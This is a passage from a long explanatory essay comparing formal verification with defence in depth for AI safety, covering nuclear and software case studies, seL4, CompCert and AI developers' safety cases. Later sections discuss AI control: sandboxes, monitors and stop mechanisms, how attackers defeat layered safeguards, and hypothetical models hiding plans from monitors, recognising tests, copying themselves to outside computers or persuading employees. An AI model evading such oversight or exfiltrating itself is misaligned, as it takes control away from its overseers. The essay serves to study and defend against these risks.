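Some of his critics replied that he was attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. He described supporters of guaranteed safe AI as mostly wanting failure rates of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues want that where possible, but would also accept a proved limit on the probability of failure, or a guarantee that holds for a fixed period. One critic added that nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens.

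This is a fair reply for known pathogens, but such a machine would only enforce a list of bad sequences and would not stop a new one. Dickson takes the more ambitious goal from Dalrymple and colleagues, whom he quotes as hoping to show that, for a given machine and sequence, the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

Omohundro suggested default deny instead. A synthesiser would make only sequences that a regulator has digitally signed, and would erase its keys if anyone tampered with it. Engineers would then have to prove properties of signatures and hardware, which is much more practical than proving properties of the human body. People would still have to decide which sequences to sign. Hatfield-Dodds considers this sort of decision the hard part, and challenged supporters to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous work without blocking valuable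 research.

Omohundro's more general reply was that one can prove limits on what a system does without simulating it. He gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight is at distance *x* from rest and moving at speed *v*, and there is no friction, its total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, where *m* is the mass and *k* the stiffness of the spring. The first term can't be negative, so ½kx² can never exceed E, and the weight can never be further from rest than √(2E/k). With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, it stays within 10 centimetres for ever. Nobody had to work out where it would be at any particular moment.

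A sceptic in the discussion doubted that anything so neat exists for a mind built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems will be hard to predict in detail, but said designers can still confine them and prove they stay confined. The gate on the water tank works this way because it controls the only pump and the physics is simple. The argument over Dickson's examples is really about how many dangerous situations have such a gate.

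Omohundro also raised the container ship that lost power in 2024 and knocked down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. He asked what a guarantee against such failures would be worth. Another participant asked how anyone could prove that a ship will not lose power. He said that a proof modelling every atom of the ship could never be finished, while one using the circuit diagram would be finished at once because power supplies on circuit diagrams never fail. With a model between these two, he thought, one could at most prove that a modelled power supply survives a list of modelled threats. Omohundro answered that engineers can't prevent every physical failure, but can limit how likely each one is and how much damage it does, for example with an anchor that drops automatically when the power fails.

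### Harmless to everything else

A stronger objection in the same discussion came from someone who likes proof-carrying code. He thought it realistic to prove that a program meets its specification on any input, but harder to prove that the program will not damage some other system.

Suppose a program sends ordinary queries to databases over the Internet. One server runs an old version of MySQL with an undiscovered bug, which a certain sequence of these queries triggers. To prove the program harmless, the developers would have to rule out that sequence without knowing what it is. They could forbid the program to affect anything, but then it would be useless. Otherwise their model would have to include every system the program might touch, with all its unknown bugs.

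This objection is more serious than a complaint about sloppy models. Researchers can prove that a program resists attack because the unknown part is the input, and a proof can cover every possible input. To prove that the program does no harm, they would have to reason about the rest of the world, and they have no description of it to work from.

Omohundro's position suggests answering this objection by verifying the database. He has said that he mainly wants to protect infrastructure from AI, not to prove that an AI's own conduct is safe. If no query can make the server break its specification, it no longer matters which queries the program sends. Each owner then has to describe only her own system, which she is much better placed to do.

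The answer works for things that people can rebuild, but old servers will stay in use for years. Omohundro expects the transition to be dangerous, with large AI-powered attacks probably coming before most replacements. Human bodies and minds also can't be rebuilt to a specification. Wei Dai imagined an AI that gets past an impregnable fortress without breaking a lock, by giving the fortress's owner a very convincing but mistaken philosophical argument. Stating formally what went wrong would require a definition of what it means to subvert a person.

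### Programs that nobody can verify

Other critics argue that verification fails even without the complications of the physical world, because mathematics limits what anyone can prove about programs. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any given program will ever open a certain valve. For any program P that never opens the valve itself, we could write a new program that runs P and opens the valve if P finishes. Running the checker on the new program would then reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every P, so the checker can't exist. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, apart from trivial ones that all programs have or all lack.

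Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses these theorems to argue that no fully general AI can be certified as permanently safe. Real computers are finite, so one can in principle check any fixed machine case by case. But no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite machines, and even one machine may have far too many cases to check. Chess, for example, is finite, but its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions are far too many to search. This weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that a safe computer always has a proof of its safety, because the proof may be too long for anyone to find or store.

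Gumbau Mezquita then considers an AI that rewrites itself. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, according to the paper, because a supervisor clever enough for the job would also need a supervisor.

Omohundro replies to such arguments that nobody needs to verify every program. Engineers can choose to build programs they know how to verify and refuse to run the rest. He is right as a matter of logic, because Turing's theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs, and many programs are still easy to verify. A system that runs only programs with valid proofs will reject some safe ones, but it will never run one that violates the specification in the model.

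Gumbau Mezquita accepts part of this, conceding that the theorem about self-modification may not apply if designers give up some generality and allow an AI to change itself only in a few fixed ways. But the paper also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate. This does not follow, because an AI could keep changing and adopt each change only if it comes with a proof, even though no algorithm can judge every change the AI might consider.

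The paper's most sweeping theorem is that an evolving system can fool any verifier that never rejects correct evidence. It applies to verifiers that check only a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, as testing does. A proof checker works from the program itself, so it can confirm that a program which doubles whole numbers always gives an even answer, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs. The theorem therefore supports Dijkstra's view of testing but does not apply to proofs.

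The most useful AI systems are hard to verify in practice because engineers did not design them for it. *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out that even a small model contains a few billion numbers, far more than the tools can handle. Computers also round those numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact describes a different system from the one that runs. For example, in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

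Omohundro suggested calculating with ranges that are certain to contain the true values, but in a large network the ranges grow until they are useless. In his own small example, we know only that *x* lies between 0 and 1, and the simplest version of the method gives a range of −1 to 1 for *x* − *x*, which is always 0. Better methods track how values depend on each other, but tracking every dependence in a large network would take far too long.

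He prefers the solution he and Tegmark had proposed, in which nobody verifies the network, but it must supply a simple program or plan with a proof before anything dangerous happens. One critic thought such a rule would be cripplingly uncompetitive if it covered every potentially dangerous use. Hatfield-Dodds would gladly use verified software wherever it performs as well as a neural network, but he expects that for some tasks it won't, and says someone still has to deal with the risks there. The theorems about undecidability therefore settle little. The more important question is how much of the work people want from AI can be done with designs simple enough to verify.

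### A bet on a lock

Ben Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds made a bet as a small test of their disagreement. Goldhaber had written with Omohundro about projects for provably safe AI, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In 2024 Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would try to build the lock, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or because someone picked the lock. Goldhaber staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

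Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified lock design, if the proof doesn't show that the lock resists mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching copies exist. If the lock passes that stage, experts get until the end of 2027 to pick it. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if any attempt succeeds. The design must be public in advance and allow at least a thousand different keys. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone manufactured the lock, each man gives half his stake to charity.

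If the draw is left aside, the bet was worth taking only if Goldhaber's chance of winning was at least 1 in 11, or about 9%. He later put his chance below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed things up. Under its terms, the bet is still open in October 2026, with less than three months left to design, verify and build the lock.

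If the deadline passes without a lock, Hatfield-Dodds will have correctly predicted that nobody would build one, but that will be only weak evidence that nobody could have. Omohundro declined to bet for that reason, saying he was arguing that such projects should happen, not that they would.

We would have learned more from a finished lock, because building one would have forced somebody to define picking. Participants quickly asked about a motorised key that finds the right shape by feel, and one of them thought that writing a definition without holes was a large part of the problem. Omohundro proposed separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing an attacker can reach reveals the right shape. That would defeat many picking methods at once, including some that nobody has invented, but only if the model of the lock includes every way the checking part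 could affect the rest.

### Why an adversary makes the gap worse

Omohundro defended engineering models by pointing out that engineers design bridges by established rules, and few of the world's roughly five million bridges fall down. A critic replied that the rules work for builders who want the bridge to stand. He was confident that he could follow modern design rules and still build a bridge that collapsed.

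Suppose a thousand designs satisfy the rules, but three of them would collapse because of something the rules don't cover. An honest engineer, who chooses for unrelated reasons such as cost, has a 0.3% chance of picking a bad one. A saboteur who knows which three are bad picks one of them every time. If a committee improves the rules to exclude two of the three, the honest engineer's risk falls to about 0.1%, but the saboteur still succeeds every time, as long as he can find the third.

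Improving a model therefore protects against accidents in proportion to the improvement, but it may give no protection against an adversary until the last gap closes or becomes too hard to find. A system can run safely for years until somebody looks for the gap, as the British bank's cash machines did. Ordinary programs seldom access the same rows of memory often enough to flip bits in neighbouring rows, but a row-hammer program accesses them repeatedly for that purpose.

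An adversary can also turn small errors into large ones. Rounding errors in a neural network can be positive or negative and mostly cancel, so engineers treat them as random. One participant in the discussion thought that an adversary who controlled the order of the additions could make the errors accumulate and change the AI's behaviour dangerously.

Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and considered this the main reason to want proofs. His example was that mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but an adversary could interfere with the manufacture of the steel so that the models no longer apply. The formal model should therefore include the ways in which someone might break its assumptions.

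Extending the model in this way adds assumptions, perhaps about the steelworks and its staff, and the adversary can look for a gap in them. But tampering with a steelworks is harder than sending a malicious message, and Omohundro hopes that physics can set a minimum on the energy and time that some attacks would take. The defender can stop extending the model once the remaining attacks would take more resources than the target is worth to anyone. To know when that is, she needs evidence about the resources an attacker would need, which the proof doesn't provide.

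## Defence in depth and fault analysis in safety engineering

Engineers who build airliners and nuclear reactors assume that parts will break and operators will make mistakes, and try to design these systems so that an ordinary failure rarely ends in harm. They need to know how each part can fail, which failures must coincide before somebody gets hurt, and what could make them coincide. Nobody has proved that an airliner or a reactor will never kill anyone. Engineers who doubt the larger claims made for safety proofs usually have this tradition in mind as the alternative.

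### From broken parts to accidents

In failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military introduced in 1949, engineers go through a system one part at a time. They write down each way the part could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. For the town's water tank, some of the entries might look like this:

| Part | How it could fail | Effect | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
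| Level sensor | Sticks at 50 | The gate lets the AI pump in nothing while the tank drains | None until the taps run dry |
| Main pump | Motor burns out | No water comes in | The sensor shows the level falling |
| Controller | Confuses litres with cubic metres | Far too little water comes in | The sensor shows the level falling |

The engineers then rank the failures, typically by how harmful, how likely and how hard to notice they are. The stuck sensor ranks high because the display looks normal while the tank empties.

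Checking the parts one at a time can miss accidents that need two failures at once. Engineers analyse these with a fault tree, a diagram for calculating the probability of an accident from combinations of component failures. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman nuclear missile might launch by accident. The engineers write the accident at the top, ask what could directly cause it, and repeat the question for each cause. They join the causes with AND gates, where every cause must occur, or OR gates, where any one is enough.

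Suppose the town installs a second pump, which a simple float switches on when the water gets low. In a heat wave, the tank can now run dry only if the main supply fails AND the backup fails. The main supply fails if the sensor sticks OR the main pump stops OR the controller miscalculates. Let the chances of these be 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.1% per heat wave. (The figures are invented.) The chances of rare independent events roughly add up under an OR gate, so the main supply fails about 1 time in 100. Under an AND gate, they multiply. If the backup also fails 1 time in 100, the two fail together 1 time in 10,000:

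0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Engineers can also use the tree to find the smallest groups of failures that would cause the accident, and they worry most about groups that contain only one failure. If both pumps run off the same electricity supply, a long power cut is enough to empty the tank. Engineers will see this in the diagram only if it includes the electricity supply.

### The layers of a nuclear plant

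Defence in depth puts an AND gate under the accident on purpose, and nuclear engineers have worked it out in the most detail. A standard account is INSAG's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by a group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In a typical water-cooled reactor, four barriers hold in the radioactive material: the fuel pellets themselves, the metal tubes around them, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. Five levels of defence protect these barriers and, if they give way, the public:

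1. Cautious design and good workmanship keep abnormal conditions rare.
2. Instruments and control systems detect abnormal conditions and correct them.
3. Emergency systems control the accidents that the designers planned for, such as a broken coolant pipe.
4. Trained staff, with whatever equipment still works, limit accidents that go beyond those plans.
5. Emergency services outside the plant shelter or evacuate people.

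Designers choose the emergency systems by working from a list of possible accidents. INSAG accepted that nobody can guarantee the list covers the worst case, so the plant also needs an evacuation plan and staff who can improvise.

Two reactor accidents give defence in depth some support. At Three Mile Island in 1979, much of the reactor core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable building, and INSAG cites the 1986 disaster as an example of what inadequate defence in depth can cause. The two reactors differed in many other ways, so the comparison is rough.

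Layers also make reliability easier to measure. By the calculation used earlier for cars, an owner who relies on one layer that fails 1 time in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to establish that rate with 95% confidence. With two independent layers that each fail 1 time in 100, about 300 such trials of each are enough. INSAG likewise says that where the levels are independent, each part needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can check against experience. But testing each layer separately does not show whether the layers are independent, and confirming the joint rate directly would take about 30,000 trials of the two together.

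Layers can't protect against every failure. If the steel vessel around a reactor core suddenly burst, engineers couldn't rely on any independent level of defence. They therefore choose the vessel's materials carefully, inspect it regularly and build in extra strength. In such cases, much like the supporters of proofs, they have to make one component good enough to trust.

INSAG insists that a plant should not keep running with one of its defences missing merely because it has others. An operator who relies on the next layer to catch any mistake can gradually lose every layer.

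### Failures with a common cause

The most familiar picture of defence in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses, some caused by mistakes on the day and others by decisions that managers or designers made years before. They open, close and move as people repair equipment, cut corners or forget their training. Harm gets through when holes in all the slices line up.

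If the holes move independently, they will rarely line up. But in a common-cause failure, one event defeats several supposedly independent layers at once, as the power cut did to the town's two pumps.

A small number of such events can make a large difference. Suppose each of the two layers still fails 1 time in 100, but 10% of those failures come from a cause that defeats both. The shared cause then strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each layer also fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.009. The chance that both fail is about

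0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108,

or about 1 in 930 instead of 1 in 10,000. Only a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, but that cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the occasions when both fail. A third layer exposed to the same cause would improve the figure only to about 1 in 1,000. Three independent layers would have given 1 in a million.

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the generators started as intended. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, and the operators lost the use of 12 of them. Some of these were undamaged but useless because the water had ruined the switchgear that distributed their power. Three reactors melted down. The water did not reach the remaining generator, which was air-cooled, and it kept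 two other reactors safe.

If the generators had failed independently, even if each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the plant would have lost 12 or more of them about once in 85 billion emergencies. That calculation does not apply to a flood, which can disable many generators at once. INSAG had warned 15 years earlier that flooding could start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. In 2008 the plant's owner calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it did not act on the result.

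In *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), three engineers at the French power company EDF, concluded that the disaster raised many questions but confirmed the merits of defence in depth. EDF runs reactors, so it would naturally prefer that conclusion. The conclusion is fair to the principle, which had always required independent levels and precautions against floods, but it is less reassuring about practice. A well-funded operator in a strictly regulated industry knew the principle and had both the warning and the calculation, yet still left its generators exposed.

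Engineers have two main remedies for common-cause failures. They can keep the layers physically apart, so that one fire or flood cannot reach them all. They can also use diverse equipment, since two identical pumps in separate buildings still share any design mistake. Software has no physical location to separate, so its designers have to rely mainly on diversity.

In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would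 have produced. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

This could happen without the students copying each other. A year earlier, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown mathematically that programs written independently will fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 40,000. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is one in 400 of all inputs. Two programs are still safer than one, but nobody can calculate how much safer by multiplying their failure rates.

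### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson later criticised most fault analysis for assuming that accidents begin with a part that fails. She argued that complicated systems, especially those with software, can be deadly even when every part does exactly what its designers required.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that sensors in the legs registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown. The software then shut off the engines, as its specification required after a touchdown, while the lander was still about 40 metres up. The sensors were known to produce such signals and the software followed its instructions, so the engineers' mistake was in how they had combined the two.

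Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw who or what controls each process and what information each controller receives, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. For the command that runs the town's main pump, there are four possibilities:

- The controller doesn't give the command when the tank needs water.
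- It gives the command when the tank is nearly full.
- It gives the command at the wrong moment, for example before a valve opens, and bursts a pipe.
- It stops the pump too soon or runs it too long.

For each possibility, they look for circumstances that could cause it, including a controller's incorrect model of the tank. This would reveal the stuck sensor. It might also reveal an accident in which no part fails, which a table of failed parts would omit. For example, electricity is cheaper at night, so the AI lets the tank fall to 12 cubic metres by evening, which the specification allows. A warehouse then catches fire, and the fire brigade draws far more than 5 cubic metres a minute.

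Leveson and her colleagues have reported comparisons in which STPA found dangerous situations that older methods missed. Such comparisons can't reveal what both methods missed, and the results depend a lot on who does the analysis. Even so, STPA adds a systematic way to question the water tank proof's assumption that demand never exceeds 5.

### When somebody is looking for the holes

An attacker looks for the holes instead of waiting for them to line up. Suppose again that each of two layers lets through 1 random attempt in 100, and that the attacker can change the part of his attempt that deals with one layer without changing the rest. A safe with two dials of 100 positions each works like this. If each dial clicks at the right number, a thief who spins at random needs about 100 tries to set the first dial, then leaves it there and sets the other in about 100 more. If the dials are silent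 and the door opens only when both are right, he needs about 10,000 tries.

The table gives the average number of tries for three designs. For the last column, we assume that 1 failed try in 100 sets off an alarm that ends the attack.

| Design | Tries, two layers | Tries, three layers | Chance of beating two layers before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers share the same weakness | 100 | 100 | about 50% |
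| Weaknesses differ, and each layer reveals when he has passed it | 200 | 300 | about 25% |
| Weaknesses differ, and he sees only the joint outcome | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1% |

When the attacker can see his progress, each new layer adds 100 tries. When he can't, it multiplies the number by 100.

To keep the larger figure, the designer needs layers that differ, so that one trick does not defeat them all. She also needs to reveal little about why an attempt failed. A login page that shows "no such user" for an unknown name and "wrong password" for a known one lets an attacker find a valid name first and then work on the password. Showing the same message in both cases prevents this, although it annoys honest users who have mistyped their names. Response times can reveal the same information, so they should not depend on which layer refused the attempt.

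Silence protects much less if the attacker can buy the product and practise at home. He can then test each layer separately, so he again needs only about 200 tries. Even 10,000 tries take less than three hours at one per second, so the designer also has to detect attempts and respond to them. The last column shows how much this helps. An alarm that catches only 1 failed try in 100 stops almost everyone who needs 10,000 tries, but lets through a quarter of those who need 200.

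*The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers around a site that protect nuclear material from thieves are not independent layers in the sense used for reactor safety. They all serve to detect or delay an intruder, and neither detection nor delay is any use without guards who respond.

Suppose a thief needs 2 minutes to get over the fence, 3 to force a door and 5 to open the vault, and the guards arrive 8 minutes after an alarm. If the alarm is on the fence, they catch him with 2 minutes to spare. If it is on the vault, he leaves 3 minutes before they arrive. The barriers delay him by 10 minutes in both cases, so the total delay alone does not determine whether he is caught.

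### The case for layers in AI

Several people who build or study AI systems have adopted this way of thinking. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak (2025), a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, argues that developers will need many imperfect safeguards, and that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe, just as none has made computers secure. He adds that some of these safeguards must be in place early. For example, finding software flaws faster would do little good without a system for sending out signed patches.

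Barak also ranks detection above prevention. Somebody determined to make a weapon can keep rephrasing a request that an AI model refuses until one version works, but he has to escape a monitor's notice on every attempt. False alarms are also more tolerable in monitoring than in refusals, because a flagged conversation takes some of an investigator's time, while a wrongful refusal denies an honest user the answer. Barak acknowledges that such monitoring threatens privacy.

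In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used Reason's picture to present different lines of safety research as slices that cover one another's holes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes defence in depth as a way to manage risk when every available safeguard has known weaknesses. The common argument is that nobody can yet verify a large neural network, but people are using them anyway, so the practical choice is between one unreliable safeguard and several. In published tests, layered AI safeguards have made attacks harder, but attackers have still got through more often than they would if the layers were independent.

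Aviation shows what this approach can achieve and how long it may take. Barak puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one in 16 million flights, but notes that the industry took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about a hundred. He doubts that AI developers have 50 years. They also have no equivalent of safe landings, a single outcome that airlines can count.

OpenAI described its layers of defence in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During training, when it is least sure that a model will do what people intend, it relies mainly on monitoring and confinement. The model works in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, on a network with no connection to the live Internet. Once employees or customers use the model, OpenAI has to loosen the confinement and relies more on the model's training and controls in the surrounding system. It adopted stricter confinement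 and wider monitoring after an incident in July 2026 convinced it that sandboxes alone were not enough.

OpenAI has also tried to speed up its response. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. The control is built into the equipment that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. But the 35 seconds start only when the order is given, so the staff, like the guards at the vault, may be too late if the monitor raises the alarm only near the end of an attack.

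### Arguing that the layers are enough

Somebody still has to decide whether a given set of layers is sufficient. In several industries the operator must make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* proposes them for the most capable AI systems, for use by both the companies themselves and regulators.

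A safety case for the town's tank might claim that the tank will run dry at most once in a century, and support this with the proof about the gate, test results for the sensor and pumps, and evidence that the pumps have separate power supplies. A critic could challenge each piece of evidence separately. A proof can therefore be one piece of evidence in a safety case, with tests and inspections supporting its assumptions.

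In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They apply to reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports three technical parts:

- Alignment training aims to make misconduct less likely. Developers should avoid rewarding tricks, and should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested.
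- Containment means that developers attack their own sandboxes to find the gaps, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter afterwards.
- Monitoring means watching the model live, with alerts that reach a person on call and can pause the training automatically.

Developers would write the safety case before training starts. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review it, each with a veto, and that training should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. This last rule applies default deny to human oversight, since the run continues only if somebody is there to permit it.

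OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the researcher Joshua Clymer points out one reason, which is that some faults are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would probably not appear in a test of 10,000, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service with a million daily conversations. Clymer expects safety cases to be useful mostly because they make researchers think clearly about problems like this.

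The same discussion includes the objection that people told to build an argument for safety will tend to find one. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Giving several managers a veto provides some protection, but less if they all want the training run to go ahead.

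### Do the layers share one weakness?

Critics who expect AI to surpass human engineers make a more basic objection. They argue that the layers around an AI system are mostly alike, because people designed all of them, in software, against attacks that people could imagine. A system much better than people at finding flaws might therefore find one attack that gets through all of them, however many there are.

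Defenders reply that this requires the failures to be perfectly correlated. They argue that two layers are safer together than either alone, as long as the second stops some of what gets past the first and doesn't weaken the first. The earlier calculation supports this. With 10% of failures shared, the second layer still stops about 89% of what gets past the first, so the joint failure rate is about nine times lower than for one layer. If the failures were independent, it would be a hundred times lower.

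This settles the matter for accidents, but a capable attacker doesn't choose his attacks at random. Like the saboteur choosing among bridge designs, he needs only one that works. So the degree of correlation matters less than whether any attack gets through all the layers and how hard such an attack is to find.

A new layer therefore helps most if it makes that search harder, which favours layers that work on different principles. A sandbox and a virtual machine are both software with familiar types of flaw, and a model that is good at finding flaws in one may well be good at finding them in the other. Removing the network cable works on a different principle. OpenAI's *Research and releases* page also lists monitors that use a model's internal activity rather than its written reasoning. That activity might still reveal plans that the model left out of its reasoning, but only joint tests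 can show how often the two kinds of monitor miss the same thing.

Growing capability could be the common cause, since it may weaken several layers in the same year. OpenAI seems to accept part of this. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November the company proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people until developers can show that their safeguards are sufficient. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

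Some critics accept that layers add safety but argue that no combination of fallible layers makes a sufficiently capable system with badly wrong goals safe enough to build. This is a judgement about how much risk remains, and the reply about correlation does not address it.

### Starting from the harm

Fault analysis is also a kind of enumeration. Engineers list the parts and the ways they fail, or the events under each gate of a fault tree, and whatever they leave out has a probability of zero in their calculation. INSAG lists several things that are hard to express as probabilities, including common causes, the reliability of software and the habits of an organisation.

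Zvi Mowshowitz raised this worry about OpenAI's guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He thought them far better than current practice, but was uneasy about the part that asks developers to list the remaining risks, and doubted that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He was blunter about an earlier OpenAI framework in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, where he called defending only against moves that one can describe in detail "doomed".

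A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards, while a list of exploits starts from the attacks somebody has thought of. A town's water tank can run dry in countless ways, but in all of them more water leaves than enters until the level is too low. A float switch that responds to the low level starts a backup pump whether the cause is a stuck sensor, a saboteur or something nobody has considered. The engineers have to list what the switch and the backup pump need in order to work, but that list is much shorter than a list of everything that might go wrong with the main supply.

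Nuclear operators learned something similar after Three Mile Island. Their emergency procedures had required them to identify the accident and then follow the instructions for it, which didn't work for accidents nobody had foreseen. The industry added procedures based on symptoms, so that operators cool an overheating core whatever the cause. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) applies the same approach to reviewing a whole plant. Reviewers begin with the functions that must continue, such as cooling the fuel, then identify what could threaten each one and by what mechanism.

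In a 2014 article, William Young and Leveson recommended this order for computer security too. They advised analysts to begin with the losses an organisation cannot accept and the system states that lead to them, and to think about particular attackers later. This lets an analyst block a route near the harm without knowing how an attacker would get that far.

How well this works for AI depends on whether the harm has to pass through a bottleneck. Suppose a company wants to stop a model from copying itself to an outside computer, and the copy would take up a terabyte. If the only link to the outside carries at most a gigabyte a day, the transfer takes about 1,000 days whatever flaw the model exploits, provided it cannot change the limit or shrink the copy. The company would have time to notice. The same limit would not stop a model from talking an employee into something harmful, because a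 persuasive message may be no longer than a useful answer and leaves by the same link.

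## How formally verified systems have fared in practice

An operating system's kernel has full control of the machine, and other programs must go through it to use anything they don't already have access to. If the kernel is correct, an attacker who takes over one program can reach the others only in ways the owner has allowed. seL4, the first operating-system kernel with a proof of functional correctness, has been in use long enough to show which attacks remain possible despite such a proof.

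### seL4

The seL4 kernel is small because it leaves drivers, file systems and networking code, which most kernels contain, to ordinary programs. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the original proof covered 7,500. The proof, written by hand and checked by computer, ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of C. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, including a good deal of new research.

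That proof, finished in 2009, shows that the C code does what its specification requires and nothing else. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the team's later proofs that the machine code matches the C and that the kernel enforces the owner's rules about which programs may read or change what. Some of these later proofs cover only certain processors and settings.

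seL4's *What the Proof Implies* names common flaws that the proof excludes, such as buffer overflows and null pointer dereferences, in which a program follows an address that leads nowhere.

The main assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out in full, are that:

- about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct;
- the hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it;
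- the kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables properly;
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state;
- no device overwrites the kernel by writing to memory directly;
- for the proof about secrets, the model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because their model leaves out timing. They therefore claim only that secrets don't leak through the channels in the model.

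The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the places where the proof relied on the hardware or the compiler. They also found defects in versions of the kernel that the proof doesn't cover, such as the multicore version.

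The developers are reporting on their own work, although the code is public and anyone could contradict them. The record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a functional-correctness defect is a departure from the specification, and users may want something the specification doesn't guarantee. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, points out that nobody has fully proved that the specification guarantees the behaviour described in the kernel's manual. For example, while a program waits for a signal, the kernel runs other programs, but the waiting program's own data should be unchanged when it resumes. Proving this requires reasoning about everything the kernel might do in between. Sison says such proofs are almost complete for a few cases.

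### A compiler and a helicopter

A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves what the program does. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers, using a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs. If a valid program gives different answers when compiled by two different compilers, at least one compiler is wrong.

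In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point. CompCert did too, but its errors were in the front end, which reads the source code and was outside the proof. By early 2011 CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translation, after about six years of processor time. The same tests had found bugs in every other compiler, in the parts corresponding to those CompCert's proof covered.

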